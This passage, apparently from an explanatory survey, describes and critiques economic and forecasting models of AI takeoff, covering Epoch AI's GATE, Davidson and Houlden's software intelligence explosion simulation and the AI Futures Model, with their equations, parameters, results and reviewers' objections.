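Epoch AI based the parameter *a* on how long chip factories take to build. It chose χ by judgement, to make costs rise clearly more steeply than the quadratic costs it uses for ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Under the default settings, investing an amount equal to the whole existing stock of ordinary capital in one year would waste about 27% of the money. Epoch AI gives the loss as around 70% in its documentation, but it seems to have confused the share lost with the share that remains.

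GATE also limits total computation, because computers give off heat. The default limit is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, about 20 billion times the starting supply, so it has little effect before full automation.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. GATE treats all training as one continuous run of size C_T, which grows by whatever compute the planner adds. As in the Full Takeoff Model, extra computing power for a trained AI can partly replace training. GATE combines the two as

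C* = C_T ι^(1/m)

where ι (iota) is the largest useful increase in running compute, 100,000 times by default. With m = 2, two OOMs of running compute replace one OOM of training. Extra running compute can therefore make up for a training run about 300 times too small, but no more than that.

C* then determines the share of tasks that AI can perform:

f = f_0 + (1 − f_0) (log₁₀ C* − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

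This holds between a lower threshold, where automation starts to rise above its initial share f_0 (10% by default), and an upper threshold T, where AI can perform every task. T is 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, which Epoch AI took from Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution. The gap Δ between the thresholds is about 6 OOMs, so each OOM automates another 15% of tasks. Going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 5.3 OOMs, somewhat more than Davidson's 4.

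The default starting values help explain why the model moves so quickly. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to grow about 230-fold before AI could do any new tasks. But the world's AI hardware can perform about 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year, or 200 times that run. The planner could almost reach the threshold in the first year by putting all of this hardware into a single run, without buying any more chips. Real developers can't do this because each owns only part of the hardware and has customers to serve.

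Full automation is much further away because it requires a training run of about 10³⁴ effective FLOP, an increase of more than 8 OOMs. Software can supply at most 4 or 5 of these, so the planner also needs more or better chips and has to use more of them for training.

AI has to be affordable to run as well as able to automate a task. GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the compute assigned to it by the compute needed to match one person, which ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. At the model's starting prices, before adjustment costs, the hardware to match one person would cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest.

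If a task needs a training run ten times larger than the largest one so far, each digital worker needs 100 times as much compute to run. The planner can avoid this increase by training a larger model, but that leaves less compute for running AI in the meantime.

### From automated tasks to output

World output Y depends on W, the combined labour of people and AI, and on ordinary capital K:

Y = A W^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

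F stands for resources in fixed supply, such as land. By default α = 0.35 and μ = 0, so F has no effect unless the user changes μ. General productivity A stays constant.

W is a CES combination of all tasks. Labour on automated tasks is the sum of people and digital workers, while the other tasks have only people. The default ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so the tasks that AI can't do limit how much additional digital workers can raise W.

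Even with this bottleneck, partial automation can raise output substantially. Suppose AI labour is abundant on every automated task and people move freely to the others. Going from 10% to 30% automation then multiplies W by 1.9 and output by 1.5, even if capital stays the same. If this happens over two or three years, output grows by about 15–23% a year.

GATE also has an option in which no one can change tasks. People stay on their task after AI takes it over and add little, so the same increase in automation multiplies output by only about 1.3. Epoch AI treats free movement between tasks and no movement as two extremes, and leaves retraining and job searches for later versions.

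### The planner

The planner chooses investment to maximise

∫ e^(−(d−n)t) [(c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)] dt

where c is consumption per person. The discount rate d is 5% a year by default, so later consumption counts for less. The workforce grows at rate n, which is 0.25% a year. With the default η (eta) of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 63% less to someone who already consumes twice as much. Because people in the model's future are far richer, the planner cuts consumption today only if the later gains are very large.

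Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The program starts with a guess for all these choices over 160 years. It then adjusts them together, step by step, until the total value stops rising, and reports the first 80 years. The planner therefore chooses spending in 2025 taking into account what it would make possible in 2035. Davidson's model instead uses preset rates for spending, which rise only at wake-up.

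Economists often use a single planner as a shortcut, because competitive markets would make the same choices under ideal conditions. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub points out that this equivalence fails for research, because a company that makes a discovery captures only part of its benefit.

In a shorter guide, Epoch AI also warns that some surprising results may be optimisation errors, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to check. GATE has more than forty parameters, and Epoch AI's later essay *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method used to solve it as "some clunky variant of gradient descent".

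### The default run

In the default run, the planner immediately moves a large share of the world's output into AI. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* reports 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year, while *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports 24%, or $25 trillion, for 2025. Much of this money comes out of ordinary investment, and most of the return arrives later.

In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, consider this extremely unlikely. They report that growth may exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. These figures suggest that the default run reaches about 30% automation around 2027. Growth above 30% a year, which economists often call explosive, requires AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks.

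Epoch AI's launch post is less specific about full automation. It says that even with modest returns to research, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth during the transition is 2 to 20 times the recent average, or roughly 6–60% a year, and the gains build up over about a decade.

Epoch AI does not present these results as its forecast. They depend on the assumption that every task can be automated with enough compute and better algorithms. The model also lets AI replace people without anyone having to build robots for physical work, which Epoch AI gives as one reason the initial investment is unrealistic.

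### GATE A and GATE B

Potlogea and Ho compare the default run, which they call GATE A, with a more cautious run, GATE B, which switches on three options that GATE A leaves out.

The first is a research wedge, which represents companies investing too little because competitors and the public receive some of the benefits. With a wedge of 10, the planner counts only a tenth of each research dollar's effective input. According to the paper's appendix, the planner makes a complete plan from this underestimate, and the program then simulates that plan with the true returns. However, Epoch AI writes in its documentation that the wedge also lowers the true returns, which would make the option more pessimistic.

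The second is investor uncertainty. In GATE B, the planner initially assigns a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it being able to reach 100%. Once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, the planner knows that full automation is possible. Automation never actually stops in the simulation, so this option can show the effect of investors being cautious about a technology that turns out to work, but not the effect of AI stalling.

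The third is the assumption that people can't move to other tasks.

| Result | GATE A | GATE B |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in the first year | 24% of world output | About 15%, with the first two options only |
| Growth during partial automation | Can exceed 20% at 30% of tasks | 12% at 40% of tasks |
| Automation needed for growth above 30% | About 50–70% of tasks | Close to 100% of tasks |

Global growth of 12% would match the highest rates East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks between tasks restrain growth less than they had expected. Making tasks harder to substitute for one another usually didn't prevent a large acceleration.

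This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the three assumptions they changed. It is weaker evidence about obstacles absent from both runs, such as the need for robots, slow adoption by businesses and companies with enough market power to limit supply. Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more bottlenecks could force the model to give a desired answer, but leaving bottlenecks out can also do this.

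### Recommended and actual investment

Companies invest far less in AI than GATE's planner does, even after large increases. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). The 2026 figure is less than 1% of world output. The planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, about 34 times as much. In the run with uncertainty and a research wedge, it invests 15% of world output, which is still more than 20 times as much.

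The two totals cover slightly different spending. The companies' figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, but it leaves out other companies, chip factories and most research, which GATE counts. Even if the full total were three times the companies' figure, GATE's default recommendation would still be more than ten times higher than that total.

The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their tasks would create value on that scale. Spending tens of trillions of dollars might be reasonable if it could bring full automation forward by several years.

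Potlogea and Ho consider several reasons why investors don't behave this way. Companies may expect to capture little of the benefit, but the research wedge barely changes investment in the first year, possibly because it applies to research and not to buying chips. Uncertainty about how far automation can go has a larger effect. Investors may also expect regulation or high taxes on AI profits, doubt that physical work will be cheap to automate, or follow what others do.

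Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they acknowledge that AI could cause harms the model leaves out. They also accept that investors may know about something important that GATE omits. This second explanation seems at least as likely, because GATE assumes that one training run can use all the world's computers and includes no uncertainty about whether the automation rule itself is right. The investment figures are therefore better evidence of how valuable full automation would be than of how much anyone should have spent in 2025.

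### What happens after full automation

GATE models the period leading up to full automation and is of little use for studying what follows. Its list of tasks is fixed and includes only tasks that people already do. Once AI can perform all of them, more training can only make the hardest ones cheaper to run. When no such savings remain, training has no value in the model, and training compute falls to zero. In reality, developers could keep training AI to do things that no person can do.

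In GATE, AI also never does a task better than people. More compute only provides more digital workers, and productivity is held constant, so AI makes no discoveries that help the rest of the economy. Epoch AI notes that growth in models of this type usually levels off after full automation, because output then grows only by adding more chips and capital.

This omission has a technical reason. If AI research also raised general productivity, growth in many versions of the model would reach infinity in finite time. The planner's calculation, which GATE uses to choose investment, would then be hard to carry out without adding limits on energy and materials.

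A software intelligence explosion is practically impossible in the model too. Potlogea and Ho explain that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew by roughly 1,000% a year. Research input in GATE is money, so a research dollar buys no more progress when AI researchers become cheaper or more capable. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, improving software a hundredfold in the first year at the default λ would take around 700,000 times the initial research budget of $5 billion, which is over 30 times world output.

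### Reviews and replies

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this his main objection. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review that took him about three hours and for which he skimmed some sections, he argues that GATE in effect ignores superhuman performance, whether AI becomes faster or better than people. He couldn't find a clear way in the model for more capable AI to speed up research, or for automation to change how fast factories can be built. The fastest preset on the website, meant to represent the 95th percentile, was much slower than his median forecast for takeoff.

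Greenblatt also noticed that the planner divides compute only between training and running AI, and sets none aside for research experiments. He thought AI developers were already using more compute for research than for either training or running AI. He did think GATE improved on earlier models in how it represents companies using AI's earnings to build more chip factories.

The paper defends using money as the research input on the grounds that it is simple and that human labour will matter less as AI automates research. Users can also change λ to make spending more or less productive. This only partly answers Greenblatt's objection, because changing λ still doesn't make AI researchers improve along with the software. He suspected that no settings on the website could reproduce his view, though problems with the site left him unsure.

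Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that GATE is too conservative about research, and note that other critics find it too aggressive. They treat criticism from both directions as one reason to take the results seriously without being confident in them. But the errors don't necessarily cancel out. Leaving out robots and adoption delays probably makes early automation too fast, while leaving out feedback from AI-driven research probably makes later progress too slow.

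Golub was more positive and recommended publishing the paper. He particularly liked its separate treatment of software and hardware improvements. His main concern was that the model keeps ρ constant. An AI that does routine work can make experienced employees more valuable, but a better one might replace or supervise them. If ρ changes during the transition or differs across the economy, many of the model's qualitative results could change. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and also that people may find new kinds of work as AI takes over old ones.

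He also disagreed with describing AI as labour that accumulates. He argued that the algorithms and chips accumulate, while users can switch copies of an AI on and off whenever they want. Epoch AI calls its description a metaphor and expects other ways of modelling AI labour to give similar predictions.

Golub also wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would change investment, and he questioned whether companies do too little AI research. Companies don't bear the risk of losing control of weapons or of political instability, so slower development might be better for society. GATE's objective includes only consumption, and its research wedge can represent benefits that companies fail to capture but not harms they impose on others.

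## Software progress on a fixed stock of compute

In GATE, better software never makes AI a better researcher, so software alone cannot set off an explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that better software does make AI a better researcher. They consider a scenario in which AI does all AI research and nobody adds any chips, so only the software loop operates. They ask whether better software and better AI researchers would keep speeding each other up, or whether improvements would become too hard to find.

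Automated researchers would probably be plentiful from the start. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can afterwards run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that in early 2025 they could already run hundreds of thousands, and they expected many millions within a few years. The number rises because a training run 100 times larger typically produces a model that needs only about ten times as much computation to run.

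The AI copies might work slowly at first. If each copy needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to remove this limit soon after AI takes over the research.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

The condition for acceleration follows from the research equation, in which software grows at the proportional rate δ R^λ A^(−β). Suppose research effort R consists entirely of AI labour. The amount of AI labour that a company can run is proportional to its compute C multiplied by its software efficiency A. Substituting R = CA gives the growth rate

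g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Compute is constant, so the growth rate of software changes only through A. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 2^λ times as fast. It also uses up easier ideas, which makes further improvement 2^β times as hard. The value of r determines which effect is larger. Twice as many chips would make every doubling faster but wouldn't change whether progress accelerates or fades.

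Eth and Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

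In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The table shows how many days each of the first five doublings takes if the first takes a month. The rows with λ = 1 are Eth and Davidson's examples, which leave out duplication of work between researchers. The other rows assume strong duplication.

| r | λ | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
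| 0.7 | 1 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 30 | 33 | 36 | 40 | 43 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 30 | 26 | 23 | 20 | 17 |

With r = 3 and λ = 1, software would reach infinity after about 82 days. With λ = 0.3, it would take about 235 days. Duplication makes an explosion more gradual, but it also makes progress fade more slowly, because growth in the workforce was contributing less to begin with.

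Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In the first row, software improves about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. In a more extreme example, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year then brings about five years of progress at the recent pace, the second about one and a half, and the third about one.

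No real technology improves without limit, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson think AI could far surpass the first system able to do all AI research before this happens. They also expect r to be higher if AI takes over research soon, because people will have used up fewer of the easy improvements by then. They give a 30–60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if compute stays fixed and society does not deliberately slow progress. They state this range reluctantly, in a footnote, because they don't want readers to rely on it too much.

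Eth and Davidson assume that each doubling of cumulative research produces a fixed number of doublings in software, at least until software nears its limits. The support for this is mostly indirect. The costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar rule for decades, but that rule relates cost to the quantity produced, not to research alone. They acknowledge that a different relationship could overturn their analysis.

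### Simulating one doubling at a time

Davidson and Houlden turn this argument into a simulation, with two main changes. The first is that research needs compute for experiments as well as labour:

R = L^α C^(1−α)

Here L is AI labour, which is proportional to software efficiency, and C is experimental compute, which stays constant. (The equation leaves out scaling constants.) The growth rate of software is now proportional to A^(λα−β), so progress accelerates only if λα exceeds β. Davidson and Houlden write *p* for λα and *r* for λα/β. Their median values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. If research needed only labour, the same λ and β would give an r of 2.4, so fixed experimental compute brings the median case much closer to the threshold of r = 1.

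The second change is a ceiling on how good software can become.

The simulation counts any improvement in software as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because more efficient training can also produce a more capable AI, which they consider more useful than an extra copy.

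The program then works as follows:

1. It divides three months by the initial speed-up from automation to get the first doubling time.
2. It doubles software and moves the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. It multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The next doubling is therefore shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1.
4. It subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its ceiling.
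5. It returns to the second step.

A "year of progress" in the results means a year of recent AI progress from compute and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half. With compute fixed, all progress has to come from software, so one year of overall progress takes two years' worth of software progress, or eight doublings.

The simulation has four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
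|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of more parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 years of progress | 11 years | 16 years |

The first three inputs have log-uniform distributions, so the speed-up is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. The last has a uniform distribution over its range.

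With all four inputs at their medians, the first doubling takes 11 days, a large jump in speed. Doublings then become slightly faster, reaching about nine days each after nearly five months, when r falls below 1. They then slow down, and after about nine months they take longer than the first one did. The first year contains about 35 doublings, or a little over four years of progress.

### The initial speed-up, r and p

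To estimate the speed-up from automation, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3). Thinking 30 times as fast has a larger effect, 5.5 times (30^0.5), because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. Together, these changes provide 900 times as much labour and make progress about 15 times as fast.

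Davidson and Houlden also used surveys of AI researchers, which suggested speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28 times depending on the question. They chose a median of 8, lower than all three, partly because weaker AI would already have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements before full automation.

The estimate of r comes mainly from how quickly software improved as the number of researchers grew, with several adjustments. The range from 0.4 to 3.6 gives a 58% chance that progress initially accelerates. A wide range seems right because estimates for different kinds of AI software fall on both sides of 1 and depend on poor measurements, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out.

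The value of p affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. If r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, software has to double between five and six times before the pace of progress doubles. This acceleration is much more gradual than in many descriptions of an intelligence explosion.

### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning. A common estimate for the brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP over the first 30 years of life. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which would make its training 4 OOMs less efficient than human learning. They use a range of 2 to 6 OOMs because both figures are uncertain.

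They then estimate how far AI training could improve beyond human learning:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More data, since the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years | 10–100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data, since experts spend only part of their lives studying their own field | At least 3–10 times |
| Better data, such as clear explanations and demonstrations of superhuman work | 3–300 times |
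| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3–100 times |
| Combining the genetic differences that make some people more able | 3–10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3–30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between AI systems, without language | 3–10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 OOMs, and the high ones about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute for AI training had recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each OOM as one year of progress.

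*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a similar figure of about 12 OOMs for software. The figure isn't independent support, because the research organisation Forethought published both this work and Davidson and Houlden's paper.

Past gains have been much smaller. The largest that Davidson and Houlden report from Epoch AI's research is about 2 OOMs, over three years in which developers learned to match the performance of the language model GPT-2 with less compute. They cite this as a reason to doubt that the ceiling is high. But the figure measures the reduction in compute needed to reproduce an old ability, whereas the ceiling concerns how much more ability developers could get from the same compute. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it weakened the case against a high ceiling.

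How r falls as software approaches the ceiling also matters. In the simulation, r has halved by the time software is halfway to the ceiling, measured in doublings. Davidson and Houlden say this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling, or collapse much earlier because further progress needs experiments too large for the available chips.

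### How much progress fits into a year

The simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years of progress happen within one year and an 18% chance that at least ten do. Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60% and 20% and warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

The initial speed-up explains most of the one-year results. To fit three years of progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast as before, on average, and the chance of drawing an initial speed-up at least that large is 60%. For ten years of progress, it has to improve 20 times as fast, and the chance falls to 17%. The next table compares the simulation with a simpler case in which progress speeds up once and then stays at the faster pace, with no ceiling.

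| Progress | Time | Simulation | One initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | Within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | Within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | Within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | Within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a whole year, the runs in which progress accelerates and those in which it fades roughly cancel out. The feedback loop greatly changes only the chance of short, intense bursts. A single large increase in research labour would produce almost the same 60% figure, so the figure is not strong evidence that progress would accelerate itself.

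About three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, in which a company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, could end up with 30 million. These would think 120 times as fast as a person and be far more capable than the best human researchers.

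These amounts translate very roughly into a takeoff duration. Davidson and Houlden place a superhuman AI researcher about six years of progress above their starting point, and suggest that superintelligence in every cognitive field might be another four years of progress beyond that. On this scale, the 18% result is roughly the chance of going from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within a year on fixed compute. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, but that forecast also allowed for more and better chips.

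*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, also shows faster progress than most runs of the simulation. Davidson and Houlden calculate that it fits about ten years of progress into 13 months, and they give a roughly 20% chance of progress faster than that.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI gradually speeds up research over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress rose to 32%. The rise seems to come from different inputs rather than the gradual start. Because this version begins earlier, when more improvements remain to be found, they raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 to 14 years. Davidson later explained that with the same inputs, the gradual version would be slower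 than the main one. Another version, which allows for the time needed to train new models, gave almost the same results as the main one.

### Why compute is fixed, and what that leaves out

Holding compute fixed in a model tests whether better software alone could accelerate AI progress. If acceleration required more chips, the time needed to build factories would limit its speed, and governments could monitor it by tracking chips. Eth and Davidson point out that many proposals for regulating AI depend on such tracking. But a software intelligence explosion could happen inside existing data centres, where governments would learn little about the AI's capabilities by counting chips.

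The assumption is conservative because developers would probably keep adding chips. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make progress two to three times as fast. He expected it to add much less to the total progress made in a year, because software progress slows fairly quickly once r falls below 1. Ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve, but the full year might bring only about eleven years' worth.

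Holding compute fixed also leaves out progress in chip technology. Forethought estimates that better chips could increase effective compute by about 2 orders of magnitude with the current type of technology, and by about 6 in total if chips approached the physical limit on energy efficiency.

However, estimates of software progress come from a period when compute was growing, and they may not hold if it stops growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. Researchers would gain less from such changes if training runs stopped getting larger. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of r partly for this reason, but nobody has observed frontier AI research continuing for years without additional compute. A model that holds compute fixed may therefore overestimate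 software progress, even though its assumption about chip supply is conservative.

Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms. Davidson and Houlden count data as software, so in their model AI researchers improve it along with the rest of the software. But earlier developers could draw on the internet, and AI researchers may not find another source as large. They would then have to create new training tasks and examples. Davidson has called the lack of careful thought about data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most work on intelligence explosions, although he also thought that purpose-made data might be better than internet text.

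Davidson and Houlden also assume that the company never pauses to let people understand new developments, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risks. In the median case, four years of progress happen in one year, and a three-month pause would take up a quarter of that year.

### Precise calculations with guessed inputs

One reader objected that the Monte Carlo simulation and economic growth equation can make the forecast look far more rigorous than the evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden estimate a gain of 3–30 times from better learning algorithms, but they don't explain why it couldn't be 300 or three million times, and known physical laws hardly restrict it. The reader also pointed out that half the estimates of the initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess.

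Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. He argued that a precise model makes the reasoning clear and lets others try their own numbers. He accepted that the estimate for better learning algorithms was especially poorly grounded. He had obtained such figures by asking knowledgeable people to guess and having others review the results. He agreed that a wider range would be reasonable and would make very dramatic explosions more likely. After the exchange, he removed "exactly" from the paper's opening claim that it evaluates how dramatic the explosion would be.

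Uncertainty about the limits mainly affects the estimates for extreme outcomes. When Davidson raised the upper estimate for improvements beyond human learning from 10 to 16 OOMs, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of fifteen years of progress in only four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that extreme outcomes are unlikely. The three-year result depends much more on the initial speed-up. The evidence for that is also weak, but the surveys and the simple calculation give figures of similar size.

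The simulation counts greater intelligence as extra copies, but another reader doubted that any number of ordinary researchers could match one far more intelligent than any person. Davidson explained that he extrapolates from small differences in ability. If a slightly better researcher is worth three average ones, he assumes that each further improvement of the same size triples that number again. This method can represent a researcher whom no crowd could replace, but only if intelligence keeps raising research productivity at the same rate beyond the human range. If the reader is right, the gains beyond that range might be larger, because the first superhuman researcher could make discoveries that no one could make before.

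## The AI Futures Model: software feedback with compute set in advance

Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips constant and count each improvement in software as extra copies of the same AI researcher. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, computing power grows from year to year, and AI speeds up research mainly by choosing better experiments. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released the model in December 2025 and described it in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). The AI Futures Project also produced the *AI 2027* scenario.

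The modellers supply separate time series for the leading AI company's compute and its human workforce, and AI progress in the simulation doesn't affect either. METR approximates the compute series after 2030 with a growth rate that falls steadily from 100% a year to 25% a year by 2058.

The model therefore has no chip quality loop, chip quantity loop or economic loop. AI Futures Project says that leaving them out makes the model underestimate the probability of takeoffs of less than ten years. It expects hardware and economic effects to take longer than software research, but thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. The August 2026 version still leaves these loops out. It uses AI companies' revenue to estimate when AI will reach a given ability, but doesn't model companies spending that revenue on chips.

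### From coding to superintelligence

The model has three stages, although the same equations apply throughout. It tracks five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff, using 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also match the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
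| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The December version predicts its date from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The modellers guess the horizon an Automated Coder would need and convert it into effective compute. Their forecast allows for slower growth in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

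The second stage automates *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. This stage is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if the Automated Coder already has good taste, or if AI's taste improves quickly.

In the third stage, AI does all the software research and keeps improving until it approaches the limits of intelligence. In some simulations, it goes from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stops accelerating, and AI reaches superintelligence only once more compute is available. The model tracks research ability directly, and AI Futures Project calls the conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough", so the last two milestones are less reliable endpoints than the first three.

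### Why better taste needs no extra chips

The model splits coding into many tasks and adds up human and AI labour on each. It combines the tasks with a CES function whose ρ is −2, so the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. It then raises the total to a power of about 0.5, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. The result, L, goes into a second CES function together with experimental compute C:

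X = [a C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput, or how much experimental work the company gets done. Here ρ is about −0.15, and the exponent 0.65 means that doubling the compute for experiments less than doubles their value. Research taste T multiplies the whole of X to give research effort R:

R = T X

R then raises software efficiency A through the usual research equation, with λ set to 1 because X already accounts for duplicated work. Better software raises effective compute, so AI can do more of the coding tasks and its taste improves, which completes the loop.

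Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, and five of those experiments lead to an improvement. Faster coding gets experiments ready sooner, but the chips can still run only about 100 a month. Researchers with twice the taste would choose better experiments and find ten improvements per 100.

In the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland recalled that, in the model, unlimited coding labour would make software research only about 15 times as fast if taste stayed the same. That figure is very uncertain, and the modellers' 90% range runs from 2 to about 200.

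The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7. AI's taste rises in proportion to effective compute raised to a power, *m*. If compute and coding labour stay constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(m−β). Progress accelerates through taste alone if m is greater than β, which is much like Davidson and Houlden's condition that r is greater than 1. AI Futures Project calls this case a *taste-only singularity*.

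Lifland's median inputs in December fell short of the threshold, with m at about 0.25 and β at about 0.32. AI Futures Project expresses the result in terms of *uplift*, which is how many times faster software research goes with AI than with people alone. Each doubling of uplift takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last, or about 1.2 times in the median case. If the first doubling took six months, the fourth would take more than ten months. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

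Growing compute can keep progress going even when taste alone would not. With Lifland's median estimates, doubling all of a company's compute would make software progress up to about 1.9 times as fast, because larger training runs would improve the AI's taste and the company could run more experiments.

### The December 2025 forecasts

Lifland ran the model with his own inputs, then adjusted the results for factors the model leaves out. The table gives the probabilities for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence.

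| Forecast | Less than 1 year | Less than 3 years | 3 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's inputs | 26% | 43% | 57% |
| Lifland's own view | 30% | 60% | 40% |

The model's median takeoff length is about five years, and Lifland's own median is two. He told AXRP that his 80th percentile is ten years or perhaps a bit more.

Much of the difference comes from the missing hardware and economic loops. Lifland thinks these loops make it more likely that superintelligence arrives within three years even without a taste-only singularity. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model would more often make takeoff slower, but he gave this less weight. His two-year median therefore depends heavily on his judgement about feedback that the equations omit.

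Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment to the results from his own inputs, moving some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. His median was about a year and a half. He described his distribution as "eyeballed" and trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates.

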